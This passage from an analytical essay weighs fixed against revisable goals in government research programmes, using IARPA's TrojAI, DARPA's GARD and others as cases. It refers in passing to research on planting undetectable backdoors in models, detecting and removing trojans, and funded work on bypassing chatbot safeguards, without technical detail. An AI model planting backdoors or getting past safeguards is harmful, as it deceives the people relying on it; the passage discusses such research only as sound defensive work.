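All four people who wrote the 2018 paper also took part in the National Academies review. Goldstein and Kearney acknowledge in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024) that their analysis of how ARPA-E selects projects began as consulting for the agency. Nobody has done a similar statistical study of DARPA. Azoulay and colleagues know of only two academic researchers who have had access to DARPA's internal archives.

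### Arguments for fixed goals

Fixed goals make it harder for managers to avoid responsibility. Azoulay and colleagues point out that managers at agencies like DARPA have great freedom and leave after a few years, so a programme's failure may not affect their next job. A manager who can also rewrite the goal is even less accountable.

TrojAI's testers changed the models and triggers from round to round, so a lower log score in a later round might mean better software or just easier trojans. Including a fixed set of old test models alongside the new ones would have made results easier to compare across rounds.

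A fixed goal can also keep a programme from dropping unfinished work when a new topic becomes fashionable. If DARPA had moved all of GARD's money to chatbots in 2023, it would have abandoned work on the robustness of image classifiers, a problem that remains unsolved and still matters for vehicles.

These advantages depend on the results being published. Without the main results for GARD, SAIL-ON and Assured Autonomy, outsiders can't tell whether the teams met DARPA's fixed numerical targets, so the targets did little for public accountability.

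### Arguments for revisable goals

The main argument for revision is that planners cannot foresee everything that will matter. Ceylan and Ford (2002), in *Using Options to Manage Dynamic Uncertainty in Acquisition Projects*, argue that ordinary planning works when conditions are fairly stable, but that events can make the original assumptions out of date when conditions are more uncertain. They were writing about defence purchasing, where a project can take many years.

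Revision also lets a programme use new knowledge. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues published a paper on planting undetectable backdoors. If some trojans cannot be found, a programme that only detects them cannot fully succeed. Reese and colleagues say this work provided evidence that removing or neutralising trojans could be practical and could avoid some of the difficulties of detecting them perfectly. IARPA's addition of removal to TrojAI was therefore a reasonable response to the science, as well as a way to save expensive models.

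Researchers may also do better work when they can change direction themselves. Azoulay and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who could choose and modify their research, published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants had predefined aims. However, this supports giving freedom to researchers more than to managers, and a programme that must deliver a working defence needs more than influential papers.

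The most serious objection to revisable goals is that an agency can always declare them met. If a detector had to find 90% of trojans but found only 70%, a manager could lower the target to 65% and report success. ARPA-E's records can't rule this out, because the same people negotiated the milestones and rated the projects. But the agency ended some projects early, nearly all of them rated red, so its managers did not excuse every failure.

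TrojAI shows a partial solution. When the testers made ROC-AUC their main measure, they kept publishing log scores, so anyone could still check the results against the 2019 target. ARIA explained its changes to Safeguarded AI openly, but the new goal has no figure for how much software the researchers must verify, so outsiders will find it hard to say in 2027 whether the programme succeeded.

### Whether an earlier change was feasible

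**Contracts.** On DARPA's original schedule, GARD's last phase was to begin in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even if work started in April 2020, as Intel's announcement suggests, the last phase would have begun by October 2022. DARPA's last routine opportunity to change the contracts between phases probably came just before ChatGPT's release made the need for change obvious. But text had been optional from the start, so a team could have worked on it without changing the programme's scope.

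The fusion programme shows how slow renegotiation can be. Officials and companies agreed most of the milestones within two months of the selection in May 2023, but took until June 2024 to sign the contracts. During the negotiations, many companies reduced their technical milestones to avoid giving the government rights to their inventions. By the time they signed, many had already reached or nearly reached some of their early milestones. In September 2026, almost 28 months after signing, many were still negotiating milestones for the second 18-month period. Hsu and co-authors, former officials who helped to run the programme, blame much of the initial delay on colleagues who started from standard contract terms. Their account is not neutral, since Hsu now works for an investment firm.

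A similar delay at GARD would have used up most of the time it had left after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is imperfect because the fusion companies were spending mostly private money and had strong reasons to protect their inventions. Azoulay and colleagues say DARPA can fund researchers with millions of dollars "practically overnight", so adding a new project was probably much easier than rewriting an old contract. The Washington Times's report of work on bypassing chatbots' safeguards shows that DARPA could fund such research by October 2023.

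Large models would have been expensive, but TrojAI's planned hardware could have handled small ones from the beginning. The test machine in the programme's 2019 plan had 1.5 terabytes of temporary storage and a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. The largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters, which take up 6 gigabytes at four bytes each, so it would have fitted in the processor's memory. Storing 100 copies would have taken 600 gigabytes. Training a model takes more memory than running it, but the testers could have used the smallest GPT-2, which takes up only about half a gigabyte. A round with 1,000 of those would have needed less storage than the three language-model rounds of 2024.

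The U.S. Army Research Office listed the skills it wanted from TrojAI's bidders, including deep learning, cybersecurity and data mining, but did not list expertise in language. It planned for senior researchers to spend a fifth of their time on the work, which added up to at most two full-time people, not counting students and postdocs. The teams learned to work on text in 2021, so they could have tried a small text generator soon afterwards, but they would have had to drop something else, perhaps one of the rounds on object detection or malware.

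**Access to weights.** Lack of access to GPT-3's weights was an obstacle mainly for TrojAI. XAI's researchers could have tested whether GPT-3's explanations helped people, using only its prompts and answers, and SAIL-ON's teams could have connected such a model to a game. Both small experiments would have been useful, but XAI had only about a year left when OpenAI released GPT-3.

An earlier start was therefore possible mainly for TrojAI, with small models in 2021 or 2022, and for GARD, with text classifiers. The testers could have learned how to score free text before they had to do it on expensive models. They would not have learned everything about later chatbots, because GPT-2 was much worse at following instructions.

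### Wrong forecasts and narrower work

In its May 2019 TrojAI announcement, IARPA told teams to expect recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, in later work on sound and text. Google had released BERT, which uses the newer transformer design, seven months earlier. The forecast was wrong, but it did little damage because IARPA had left the details of later stages open.

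DARPA said in the ANSR announcement that the trend towards ever larger models was unsustainable. That forecast also looks doubtful, since companies kept building larger ones. Funding smaller systems that people can audit was still defensible, because military users needed them anyway.

Finishing narrower work makes sense if people still need the result and the remaining time is too short to do something else well. KI-Absicherung and Assured Autonomy meet this test because cars and aircraft continued to use small learned components, and neither programme had people or methods suited to chatbots. XAI's managers had a similar reason to complete their studies in 2021, but it did not justify leaving language models out of their discussion of future needs.

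GARD's decision to leave out text classifiers is harder to defend, because including them required neither foresight nor a new goal. The case against TrojAI is less clear, because intelligence agencies may well need trustworthy malware detectors. But after LLaMA's release it was clear that language models were spreading quickly, and each round on other kinds of model left less time for language models.

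Some newer goals also depend on a forecast of which kinds of AI will matter. DARPA, for example, has asked researchers to develop mathematical guarantees on the performance of generative AI. If another kind of system becomes more important before that work ends, the programme's managers will have to decide, as GARD's did, how much of the original problem is still worth solving.
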